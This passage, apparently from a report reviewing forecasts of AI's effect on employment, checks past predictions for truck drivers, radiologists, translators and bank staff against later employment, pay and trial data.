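Viscelli's estimate rests partly on the assumption that trucks will still need human drivers on local roads, and the success of robotaxis weakens that assumption. If trucks can drive themselves on local roads, they can skip the transfer hubs and go from one warehouse to another. Viscelli thought this would eliminate more jobs than any of his other scenarios. Aurora has said it wants to move from runs between terminals towards customers' own sites. Someone would still have to load, inspect and refuel the trucks, but warehouse staff could do that.

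### Forecasts that have come due and forecasts that have not

Seltz-Axmacher's five-year forecast was wrong, because it ended in 2022, three years before Aurora's first driverless service. The International Transport Forum cites a 2014 survey of 220 conference delegates, half of whom expected vehicles that needed no human supervision on US freeways by 2020. Three-quarters chose a date between 2018 and 2024, so most of the delegates were also wrong if their answers are applied to trucks. The Forum's disruptive scenario, with driverless trucks on half of long-distance routes from 2021, did not happen either, although the Forum had never called it likely.

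Cautious forecasts could also be wrong. A 2016 study that the Forum also cites forecast that trucks would not drive without a driver before about 2035, which was at least nine years too late.

The ten years in Ron's forecast end in March 2027. He spoke of freeways throughout the country, and a fleet of about 200 trucks in the south-west would fall well short of that. He gave no number of trucks, however, and a generous judge could count daily service on ten routes as routine. His description of the effect on jobs has held up better than his date, since drivers still do almost all of the work.

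The 2030 deadline for the 50 to 70 per cent figure has not passed, but the figure is out of reach. Driverless trucks would have to replace more than 1.3 million American drivers in four years. At 2.6 drivers replaced per truck, that would take about 500,000 trucks. If Roush built 1,000 in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would have built 15,000 by the end of 2030. Other manufacturers will build some too, but they would need to build more than thirty times as many as Roush.

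Viscelli's forecast has held up best so far. In 2018 he thought significant effects on employment were unlikely within a decade, and with nearly two years left, none have appeared. The fastest timetable he considered realistic had driverless trucks running between hubs in the south-west in 2021–2025, and Aurora's service began in 2025. The next stage, several thousand trucks by 2028, would require production to grow about as fast as Aurora and Roush hope.

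It is too early to tell whether his figure of 294,000 jobs or Goldman's estimate of job losses was right. He did not expect driverless trucks to take over most long-haul general freight until between 2033 and 2043, 15 to 25 years after he wrote. Goldman expected yearly job losses to peak in the same period. Both forecasters avoided the error of expecting job losses too soon.

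## Radiology: the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

Radiology allows a fuller test of AI's effect on jobs than trucking does. Hospitals have used AI to analyse scans for years, whereas companies have put too few driverless trucks on the road to show how they affect drivers' jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, said that people should stop training as radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images.

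### What Hinton said in 2016

At a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," in the version quoted by the podcast Data Skeptic. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. According to The New Republic, he also said there were already plenty of radiologists. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him giving the same five- and ten-year estimates and comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

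The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted what AI, his own field, would be able to do by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest. Whether his advice was sound also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what radiologists do besides reading them, and who may legally sign a report. Hinton didn't say how many jobs would be lost, but his advice makes sense only if demand for radiologists was about to fall steeply.

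The physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar forecast in September 2016, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of pathologists who examine tissue. Gans and his co-authors were more cautious in their book *Prediction Machines*. They expected people to keep five roles in medical imaging, including choosing the image, interpreting the software's output and overruling it, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicted that radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not.

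### Does AI read scans better than radiologists?

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

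The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
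| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers ran from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading was therefore within the researchers' margin of no more than 20 per cent worse, but the trial did not establish that it reduced interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Radiologists in the AI group also found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, though some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women.

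At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist and a computer. It did not test the computer alone. Neither did PRAIM, an observational study of more than 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that those who used AI called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

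Researchers mostly use old images to test software working alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used past mammograms from Norway. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the software gave the higher score to the woman with cancer about 93 per cent of the time. Other systems had reached 92 to 93 per cent on Norwegian data, and the researchers suggest that AI alone may be near its maximum accuracy. The software put about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening, in its highest risk category. But in MASAI that category included roughly a tenth of all mammograms, nearly all from healthy women, so the result is not a clear win over human readers.

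Outside breast screening, AI matches or beats trained radiologists on some tasks, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. But most tools look for one finding in one type of image, as Deena Mousa explained in a 2025 Works in Progress article that Gans quotes. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of tools to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

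Newer software drafts whole reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's program for chest X-rays, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported in June. It gave the same status to a rival program from Harrison.ai in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

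Hinton's capability forecast was therefore right by his later date of 2026 for only some of the images that radiologists read. A hospital would need software that covered most of those images before it could do without radiologists.

### Reading without a radiologist in 2026

The US market had 25 AI radiology products in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). By early 2026 it had 1,041, according to a CNN report on GRASP Lab's page *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Hospitals do not necessarily adopt approved products. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, but in 2024 a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that their workstation had only one rudimentary AI package.

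In most of these uses, a radiologist still reads the image, but Europe has begun to allow exceptions. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to identify clearly normal chest X-rays and remove them from the radiologist's worklist, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Oxipit (2025) says its software reports up to 80 per cent of routine healthy chest X-rays on its own at one of Lithuania's largest public clinics, where radiologists handle over 2,700 chest X-rays a month.

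In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first such certificate for breast screening. Its software may report a mammogram without a radiologist if it classes the scan as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode straight away, and national guidelines will determine when they can. In 2026, then, software does read some scans without a radiologist, but it is only permitted to do so for scans that look normal.

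### Radiologists' numbers, pay and workload

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Published counts suggest slightly slower growth. The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists in patient care in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19*. By 2022 there were 38,306, according to a *Journal of the American College of Radiology* study described in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The two counts appear comparable, because both imply about 34,200 radiologists in 2010. If so, the number grew by 5 per cent in six years, or about 8 per cent over ten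 years at the same rate.

This is slower than the growth before Hinton's forecast. The number of radiologists rose by 13 per cent between 2006 and 2016, so extending that trend would have overestimated later numbers. It would still have been far more accurate than Hinton's forecast.

Radiologists' average pay rose 9 per cent to $571,000 in 2025, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape, reported in Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Pay for all physicians rose about 3 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physician compensation up 3% in 2025, but not all specialties saw raises*. Only about 177 radiologists answered the Medscape survey, but Doximity, an online network for doctors, had reported almost the same average, $571,749, a year earlier, according to AuntMinnie's *Doximity*.

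Employers also have trouble filling posts. The recruitment platform RadBoard counted 7,469 radiology job advertisements in May 2026, about one for every five radiologists. Of these, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The number of vacancies may be lower, because several recruiters can advertise the same post and some of the jobs are temporary.

Training programmes did not follow Hinton's advice. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of radiology residency positions rose by about a third to 1,449. There were 5,630 residents in 2024. If programmes had stopped admitting people in 2016, the workforce would now be missing about 6,000 radiologists (five yearly groups of roughly 1,200), or 16 per cent of the 2022 total. It is too early to say whether the advice was bad for trainees. Training takes about ten years after college, so students who entered medical school in 2016 are only now starting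 to practise, and many will work into the 2050s.

Imaging volume has grown much faster than the number of radiologists. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* cites a study of 46.4 million examinations at 167 US practices, which found that volume rose by 31 per cent between early 2018 and early 2024. Practices have been merging, which could inflate this figure. But if national volume rose by a similar amount and the number of radiologists by about 5 per cent, each radiologist was handling about a quarter more examinations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 25 per cent rise in case loads over nearly the same period.

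### Why demand for radiologists did not fall

One explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. Mousa puts reading at about a third of their time. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach, and sometimes perform procedures. Hinton told Big Technology (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026) that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did nothing but interpret scans. The other duties limit how many jobs AI could eliminate, but they cannot explain a shortage. If AI had taken over all the reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer hours from radiologists.

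Growth in the number of scans explains more. Hinton now says that health care is "elastic", meaning that doctors order more scans when AI makes reading them cheaper. Bessen's model describes the same mechanism, but there is little evidence for it in radiology. Americans would have needed more scans even if prices had not fallen, because the population was ageing and more people had health insurance. The number of scans was also growing quickly before most radiologists had much AI to use. The extra scans kept radiologists busy, but nobody has shown that AI caused much of the increase.

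The supply of radiologists is also limited by the number of training places and takes many years to adjust, so the 10 per cent growth in their number is weak evidence about AI. With thousands of posts already unfilled, demand could fall noticeably before any radiologist lost a job. Pay would react sooner, and it has risen faster than other doctors' pay, so the 9 per cent rise is better evidence against Hinton's forecast than the headcount is. The forecast may itself have worsened the shortage by putting off students, and the trainee in The New Republic knew a few who had chosen other careers. But the growth in residency positions suggests that the effect was small.

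Some tools also work less well on data unlike those their developers tested them on. Vara acknowledges that even a good model's accuracy can drift with new machines, new clinics or a different mix of patients, and its monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if this happens. Having a radiologist check the software is only a partial safeguard. In a study described by Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave them wrong predictions. In breast screening, though, results from ordinary German clinics have been good. Poor performance in new settings is a more plausible obstacle for rare conditions, for which developers have few training images.

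There are also legal and financial barriers. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be liable if software working alone missed a cancer. Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could harm more patients than one careless doctor. According to Mousa, a developer that retrains a model also needs new approval from the FDA.

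At least one large employer says these rules stop it from replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. He wanted AI to do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays and radiologists to check the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that radiologists called his remarks "dangerous" and "naive", and cites Stanford researchers' finding that AI tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. Neither Katz nor the radiologists are neutral, since his budget and their incomes are at stake.

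The explanations probably mattered at different times. For most of the decade the tools were too narrow to replace a radiologist, so rules against doing so made little difference. Now that software can screen mammograms and draft reports, the rules constrain hospitals more. Throughout the period, the number of scans grew, so radiologists spent the time they saved on one patient on the next.

### iKang, where AI did reduce the number of radiologists

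Radiologist jobs can fall when the number of scans stays level, as they did at iKang Healthcare, a Chinese company that sells annual check-ups, mostly to employers for their staff. It cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160 while still reading up to 8 million images a year, according to *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026).

Each of iKang's more than 150 branches used to have two or three radiologists, who read only the images taken there. In 2021 the company began testing software that reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, and in 2025 it extended the software to all branches. A radiologist still reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement. iKang estimates that reading time fell by about half. The company then moved most of the work to 16 regional centres and kept mainly its more experienced radiologists, at higher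 salaries.

AI accounts for only part of the reduction. With a total of 8 million images a year, the average radiologist's workload rose from 20,000 images to 50,000, or 2.5 times as many. Halving the reading time would double output and cut 400 jobs to 200. The other 40 cuts, which bring the total down to 160, would then come from pooling the work, keeping the better readers and paying them for extra output. Pooling might have saved some labour even without AI, since a branch with its own radiologists cannot lend them to a busier one. Gong and colleagues argue that the time AI freed made the regional centres possible.

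The quality figures come from the company, which reports fewer missed diagnoses and about half as many complaints. Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and do not report what happened to the 240 radiologists who left. Even so, the number of radiologist jobs at iKang fell by 60 per cent while a human still read every scan, which counters the claim that radiologists are safe as long as that is required.

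iKang differed from American hospitals in several ways. Its radiologists did little except read scans, which matches Hinton's picture of the job. It also screened mostly healthy people, and its customers probably had no reason to buy more scans just because reading them cost iKang less. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic, which treats complex cases, increased its radiology staff from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

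### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Commentators often use radiology to argue that fears about AI and jobs are exaggerated. Radiologists' work looked unusually easy to automate, so Gans argues that if they are thriving, people in other jobs should be more confident about their own.

One objection to treating radiologists as an early indicator for other workers is that the law protects them. A hospital cannot replace a radiologist with a cheaper unlicensed worker or a computer, insurers will not pay the hospital if it does, and a patient may sue if something goes wrong. Translators and customer service staff mostly lack such protection. If radiologists kept their jobs because of licensing and payment rules, we can infer little from their case about workers whose employers are already free to replace them with a machine.

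Katz's remarks support this objection, but it can be overstated. Safety rules are partly a response to how well the tools work, and regulators in Europe have started to relax them for normal scans as developers produced evidence. The rules also don't explain why doctors ordered so many more scans. Even so, radiology gives little reason to expect employment to hold up in an unlicensed occupation with flat demand.

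### What Hinton still maintains

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he said deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said his original timing was off by about a factor of three. Tripling the original five years would move the date to 2031. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

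The prediction is more defensible if it is limited to image analysis, but the advice to stop training radiologists is still unjustified, because the software would do only a third of their work.

In June 2026 Hinton told Big Technology that his 2016 forecast had been "a bad prediction", but maintained that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted in a few tricky cases. He gave no date, so this forecast is harder to score than the first. He said he did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists. He was more definite about call centres, where he thinks demand is much less elastic and expects AI to replace all the staff.

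## Translation: forecasts and the effect of machine translation

Many writers expected translation to be among the first professions that AI would disrupt, because Google Translate has offered a free substitute since 2006 and employers face fewer legal obstacles to replacing a translator than hospitals face to replacing a radiologist. Nobody needs a licence to translate a hotel website, for example. The US government, however, expected translation to grow much faster than the average occupation.

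### Opposed forecasts

Fears grew after 2016, when Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural network that produced much more fluent text. The essay *The Disruptions of Neural Machine Translation* repeated an estimate that machines would outperform human translators by 2024, and placed the language industry among the first that AI would disrupt. The estimate came from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who had given 2024 as the date when machines would match an untrained bilingual person, not a professional translator.

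Translators also often appeared near the top of media lists of the jobs AI was most likely to eliminate, according to Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024). A ranking gives no date or quantity, so we can check only the implied claim that the profession would soon shrink.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected employment of interpreters and translators to grow. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) noted that BLS thought translation software had limits and demographic change would raise demand. The table compares five BLS projections with later counts. The 2016–26 figures are from Slator, a language-industry news service, the 2023–33 figures are from a later Slator report, and the 2025 count is from BLS's *Interpreters and Translators*.

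| Period | Projected growth | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| 2016–26 | +18% (68,200 to 80,300) | +8% by 2025 |
| 2019–29 | +20% | Slightly below the 2019 level in 2025 |
| 2023–33 | +2% (78,300 to 80,100) | −6% by 2025 |
| 2025–35 | +2% (73,900 to 75,400) | Not yet due |

BLS's projection for the first decade was 27 percentage points too low, and its projections since then have been too high. To meet the 2016–26 projection, the occupation would have to add 6,400 jobs in the final year, after losing 1,400 the year before. BLS has cut its projected growth to 2 per cent, but even that may be optimistic, because it now projects fewer jobs for 2035 than it counted in 2023. Comparisons across 2018 are rough because the occupation codes changed.

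### How growth can hide displacement

An occupation can grow while machines take over part of its work if demand for the rest grows faster. Globalisation and lower prices both raised demand for translation throughout the 2010s. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, estimated that a machine draft corrected by a person cost about 60 per cent as much as a conventional translation. Many clients used the saving to have more text translated, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023). Lommel said the usual alternative for low-budget texts was "no translation", a situation in which Bessen's model predicts elastic demand.

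Translators can lose work even when demand rises. If the price per word falls by 40 per cent, clients must order 67 per cent more words to keep total spending level. If they do, and translators correcting machine drafts get through twice as many words per hour, the industry's revenue is unchanged but translators work 17 per cent fewer hours. CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23 per cent between 2012 and 2022 after inflation, but the growth could have gone to agencies and software firms instead of translators.

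The official count also combines translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, under a single BLS occupation code. Schools and hospitals, where much of the work is interpreting, account for 22 per cent of the jobs. US civil rights law requires some institutions, such as courts and schools, to provide language services, and BLS expects video relay calls to create more work for sign language interpreters. Text translation websites cannot do most of this work, so growth in interpreting could have hidden a decline in written translation.

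### Google Translate and local translator jobs

In 2025 Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate how many more translators there would have been without machine translation. Frey is the same economist who helped produce the 47 per cent estimate. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. To measure use of the app, they took local interest in Google Translate, as shown by Google searches. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

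ΔLᵢ = α + βGᵢ + εᵢ

Here ΔLᵢ is the growth of translator employment in area i, Gᵢ is the growth in local use of Google Translate, and εᵢ is everything else that affects translators' jobs there. A negative β means translator employment grew less where use of the app grew more.

That pattern alone would not show that the app caused the difference. A city short of translators might turn to Google Translate because it could not hire anyone, and a city with many new immigrants might both use the app more and hire more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but affects translator jobs only through that use. If Z is the instrument, the estimate becomes:

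β = Cov(Z, ΔL) / Cov(Z, G)

Suppose places with a high value of Z had 10 points more growth in use and 7 points less growth in translator jobs. Dividing −7 by 10 gives an effect of −0.7. This estimate is reliable only if Z affects translator jobs only through use, which no test can fully confirm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey added placebo regressions, which look for an effect where there should be none.

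Both methods pointed to fewer translator jobs. According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the research, each 1 per cent rise in machine translation use lowered translator employment growth by 0.7 percentage points. Frey estimates in an essay on the results that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. In other occupations, job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also grew more slowly where people used machine translation heavily, though the effect was smaller in IT and engineering.

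A loss of 28,000 jobs can go unnoticed when total employment is growing. BLS counted 58,400 interpreters and translators in 2010 and 78,300 in 2023, an increase of 34 per cent. With 28,000 more in 2023, the increase would have been 82 per cent, or about 4.7 per cent a year. That rate is high but believable, since the occupation grew by 4.1 per cent a year between 2008 and 2018 even with Google Translate available.

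Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks, objects that searches reflect consumers reading web pages, whereas most paid translation is for companies with long-term suppliers. He also thinks some of the missing jobs may have moved abroad, according to Gomes's article on the company's website, *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* Fairman sells translation tools and so has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. His third objection, that agencies rarely advertise for translators, is weaker because the employment estimates use census survey data and the advertisements mainly concern language skills in other jobs.

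The local design has another weakness. A translator in Denver can work for a client in Boston, so there is no strong reason to expect Denver's use of Google Translate to determine how many translators live there. The link is more plausible for interpreters, who often work on site, but the app was a poorer substitute for them. The occupation is also small, with roughly 70,000 jobs across 695 areas, or about 100 per area. A survey of 1 per cent of the population would reach about one of these workers in the average area.

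The direction of the effect is better established than the national total of 28,000. Comparing areas shows whether heavy users of machine translation did worse than light users, but not what happened to all of them together. If cheaper translation led companies across the country to order more of it, the comparison would miss those gains and 28,000 would be too high.

### Evidence from freelance platforms

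Online marketplaces record individual jobs, so they allow a more direct test. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the number of jobs in a comparison group from the change in the group that the new system affected. This cancels out anything that altered demand equally in both groups, such as the platform's growth.

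The number of human translation jobs fell, both across the market and for individual translators. The drop was larger for analytical texts than for those with cultural or emotional content. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the research, describes the drop as "considerable" for languages that Google's neural system could translate, and says that standardised jobs were affected more than creative ones.

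Over nearly the same period, from May 2016 to May 2019, the number of translators and interpreters on American payrolls rose by 15 per cent. The two results are compatible. People who buy a single translation online are probably more willing than a hospital or a law firm to accept machine output, so a decline could start in the online market long before it reached salaried staff.

ChatGPT had a similar effect. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could not easily do. In a matched sample of 2,276 people, the number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by an estimated 9.0 per cent (a change of −0.094 in the logarithm).

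*How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026, cites a much larger fall. Advertisements for new translation projects on major online marketplaces dropped by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index. The 9 per cent is an early effect on each translator, measured against a comparison group, while the 50 per cent is the fall in the whole market and includes any general slump in online freelancing. ChatGPT's effect on the market by late 2024 was probably somewhere between the two.

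### Post-editing and translators' pay

For many translators, the bigger change was the move to post-editing, in which software translates the text and a person corrects it. Agencies expect this to be faster than translating from scratch and pay less for it. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works with legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field cut rates per word by about half.

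Because they are paid by the word, Čermoch would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn as much per hour as before, and the other translator twice as fast. Many translators say they can't. A careful post-editor has to check the machine's version against the original, and mistakes in fluent text are easy to miss. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, called post-editing "two or three times harder" than ordinary translation. These accounts come from people with reason to complain, and Lommel expected faster work to make up for lower rates eventually. But *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), a review, also describes poorly paid post-editing that platforms impose on translators, and cites reports of people leaving the industry and of a shortage of skilled subtitlers.

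Specialist translators did better. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents between English and Spanish, told Understanding AI that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, which means confidence in someone, although Spanish has 20 or 30 ways to express the legal concept. Current models would probably avoid that mistake, but courts and government agencies may still require an expert translator to sign the document. Duolingo, the language-learning company, used people to translate every button in its app because a mistake there would be serious, while cutting some of the contractors who translated its less popular courses.

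The division between routine and specialised work is unstable. Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and less skilled people take it on. Some companies have begun to drop the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's version. Post-editing may therefore be a step towards full automation for routine texts.

Official statistics show only a mild version of this. Median pay for interpreters and translators fell by 8 per cent after inflation between 2010 and 2021, then rose in cash terms to $60,170 in May 2025. According to *Interpreters and Translators Salary* on WageDex, a site that republishes BLS data, that was 16 per cent above May 2019, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5 per cent. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) cites research by Frey that found a different pattern, in which wages dipped after Google Translate appeared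 and recovered as translators moved to harder work.

BLS's wage figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 28 per cent of the jobs and are the ones whose rates agencies cut. The figures also include interpreters, whose pay may have risen. A sharp fall in freelance translators' incomes could therefore leave the official median almost unchanged.

### Translators' share of US employment

The Financial Times newsletter also reported that translators' share of US employment was almost 20 per cent below its peak, and that the number of translators had fallen markedly in five years. It said the data covered only employees, so they probably came from BLS's employer survey. The table combines WageDex's copy of that survey with BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*.

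| May of | Interpreters and translators employed | Average yearly change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 33,680 | |
| 2011 | 47,950 | +9.2% |
| 2015 | 49,650 | +0.9% |
| 2019 | 58,870 | +4.3% |
| 2021 | 52,170 | −5.9% |
| 2025 | 52,060 | −0.1% |

The number of employees fell by 11.6 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while total US employment grew by about 4.6 per cent, so translators' share of employment fell by roughly 15 per cent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of peak. By May 2020 the pandemic had reduced total employment proportionally more than translators' jobs, which temporarily raised their share. Measured from 2020, the fall would be closer to 20 per cent.

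The finding is broadly right, but the timing does not fit the newsletter's explanation that newer AI tools continued what Google Translate had begun. Almost all of the fall came before May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The pandemic is a more likely cause, and BLS also changed its occupation codes and estimation method around then. Since 2021 the number of employees has been flat, and their share has fallen only because other employment grew. Earlier, growth had slowed sharply after 2011, around the time the Google Translate app came out, but it picked up again between 2015 and 2019, just as neural translation arrived.

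The number of self-employed, by contrast, fell from about 25,100 in 2023 (32 per cent of 78,300 jobs) to 20,700 in 2025 (28 per cent of 73,900). This accounts for the entire drop in the official total. Estimates of the self-employed in such a small occupation are imprecise, and their number appears to have jumped between 2021 and 2023. But the fall matches the evidence from freelance platforms, and it is the best sign in the official figures that language models have reduced the work available to translators.

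### Evidence from other countries

An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, used online vacancies to track demand for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Demand was stable, according to *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023), written for Lightcast, which supplied the data. This agrees with the American payroll figures for the first years of neural translation. Both sources miss freelance work, which agencies can send out without advertising a vacancy.

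Freelancers in poorer countries may have the most to lose. The Financial Times notes that people in lower- and middle-income countries gained from the boom in online office work during the 2010s and are now highly exposed to AI. If some American translation work moved to these countries, as Fairman suggests, the US figures would overstate the early losses worldwide and miss many of the later ones.

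### Which forecasts erred, and when

The United States had more salaried translators and interpreters in 2019 than before neural translation arrived, so people who expected it to wipe out the profession quickly were wrong. The AI researchers were about right on when machines would reach amateur-level translation. The mistake was to assume that customers would use it to replace all professional work, when many used it for texts they would never have paid anyone to translate.

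BLS made the opposite mistake a little later. It projected 20 per cent employment growth for 2019–29, which was more accurate than extrapolating the previous decade's 49 per cent would have been, but it still did not foresee the downturn. BLS continues to argue that computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do in most cases". But employment can fall even if machines never reach that standard, if clients accept slightly worse translations that are cheaper.

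A headcount was also a poor measure of what most worried translators. It counts a subtitler who lost 70 per cent of his rate the same as before, and groups him with hospital interpreters. Rates per word, hours worked and freelance incomes would have shown the damage earlier, but no official series tracks them. The economist Daron Acemoglu came closer in 2024 by forecasting pay instead of jobs. He told Michigan Public that most translators' incomes would probably fall, while elite workers such as literary translators and diplomatic interpreters might escape. He gave no amount or date. Freelancers' accounts support his forecast more than the official data do, because employees' median pay still rose by 1.2 per cent in cash terms between May 2024 and May 2025.

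## Banking and finance: forecasts of staff cuts

Several forecasts of staff cuts in banking came from the industry's own executives, whereas forecasts about radiologists and translators came mostly from outsiders. Executives know their own operations and decide how many people to employ, but they may have reasons to talk about job cuts whether or not machines can do the work. The deadlines for most of the banking forecasts have now passed.

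### What the forecasts covered

The most detailed forecast came from analysts at the US bank Citigroup. In *Digital Disruption*, Ghose, Tian and colleagues (2016) expected the number of US bank staff to fall from 2.57 million in 2015 to 1.80 million in 2025, and the number in Europe from 2.89 million to 1.82 million. They described this as a cut of about 30 per cent, but the European figures imply 37 per cent. They expected the decline in staff to speed up from about 2 per cent a year to 3 per cent, because branches and their staff made up about 65 per cent of a large bank's retail costs and customers were moving to their phones. Their argument was about mobile banking and the automation of routine processing, and AI played little part in it. They named the official statistics they used, which makes their forecast unusually easy to check.

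Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays, gave a wider range. He predicted that the number of branches and staff in financial services might fall by at least 20 per cent and as much as 50 per cent over ten years, according to *Your Neighborhood Bank Is About to Have Its 'Uber Moment'* (Mount, 2016).

In September 2017 Vikram Pandit, who had run Citigroup during the financial crisis, said AI and robotics could eliminate 30 per cent of banking jobs within five years, half the earlier timetable (American Banker, *Ex-Citi CEO Pandit*). Bach (2017), in *The Former Head of Citigroup Says 30% of Bank Jobs*, reported that the 30 per cent applied only to "certain roles".

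John Cryan, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, was asked whether robots would take as many as half of the bank's nearly 100,000 jobs. According to finews.asia's *John Cryan*, he replied "I guess, something like", then said he didn't know but it would be "some big number definitely". He is often quoted as predicting that machines would replace half of the staff, but the figure came from the questioner. He gave no date, so nobody can score the remark.

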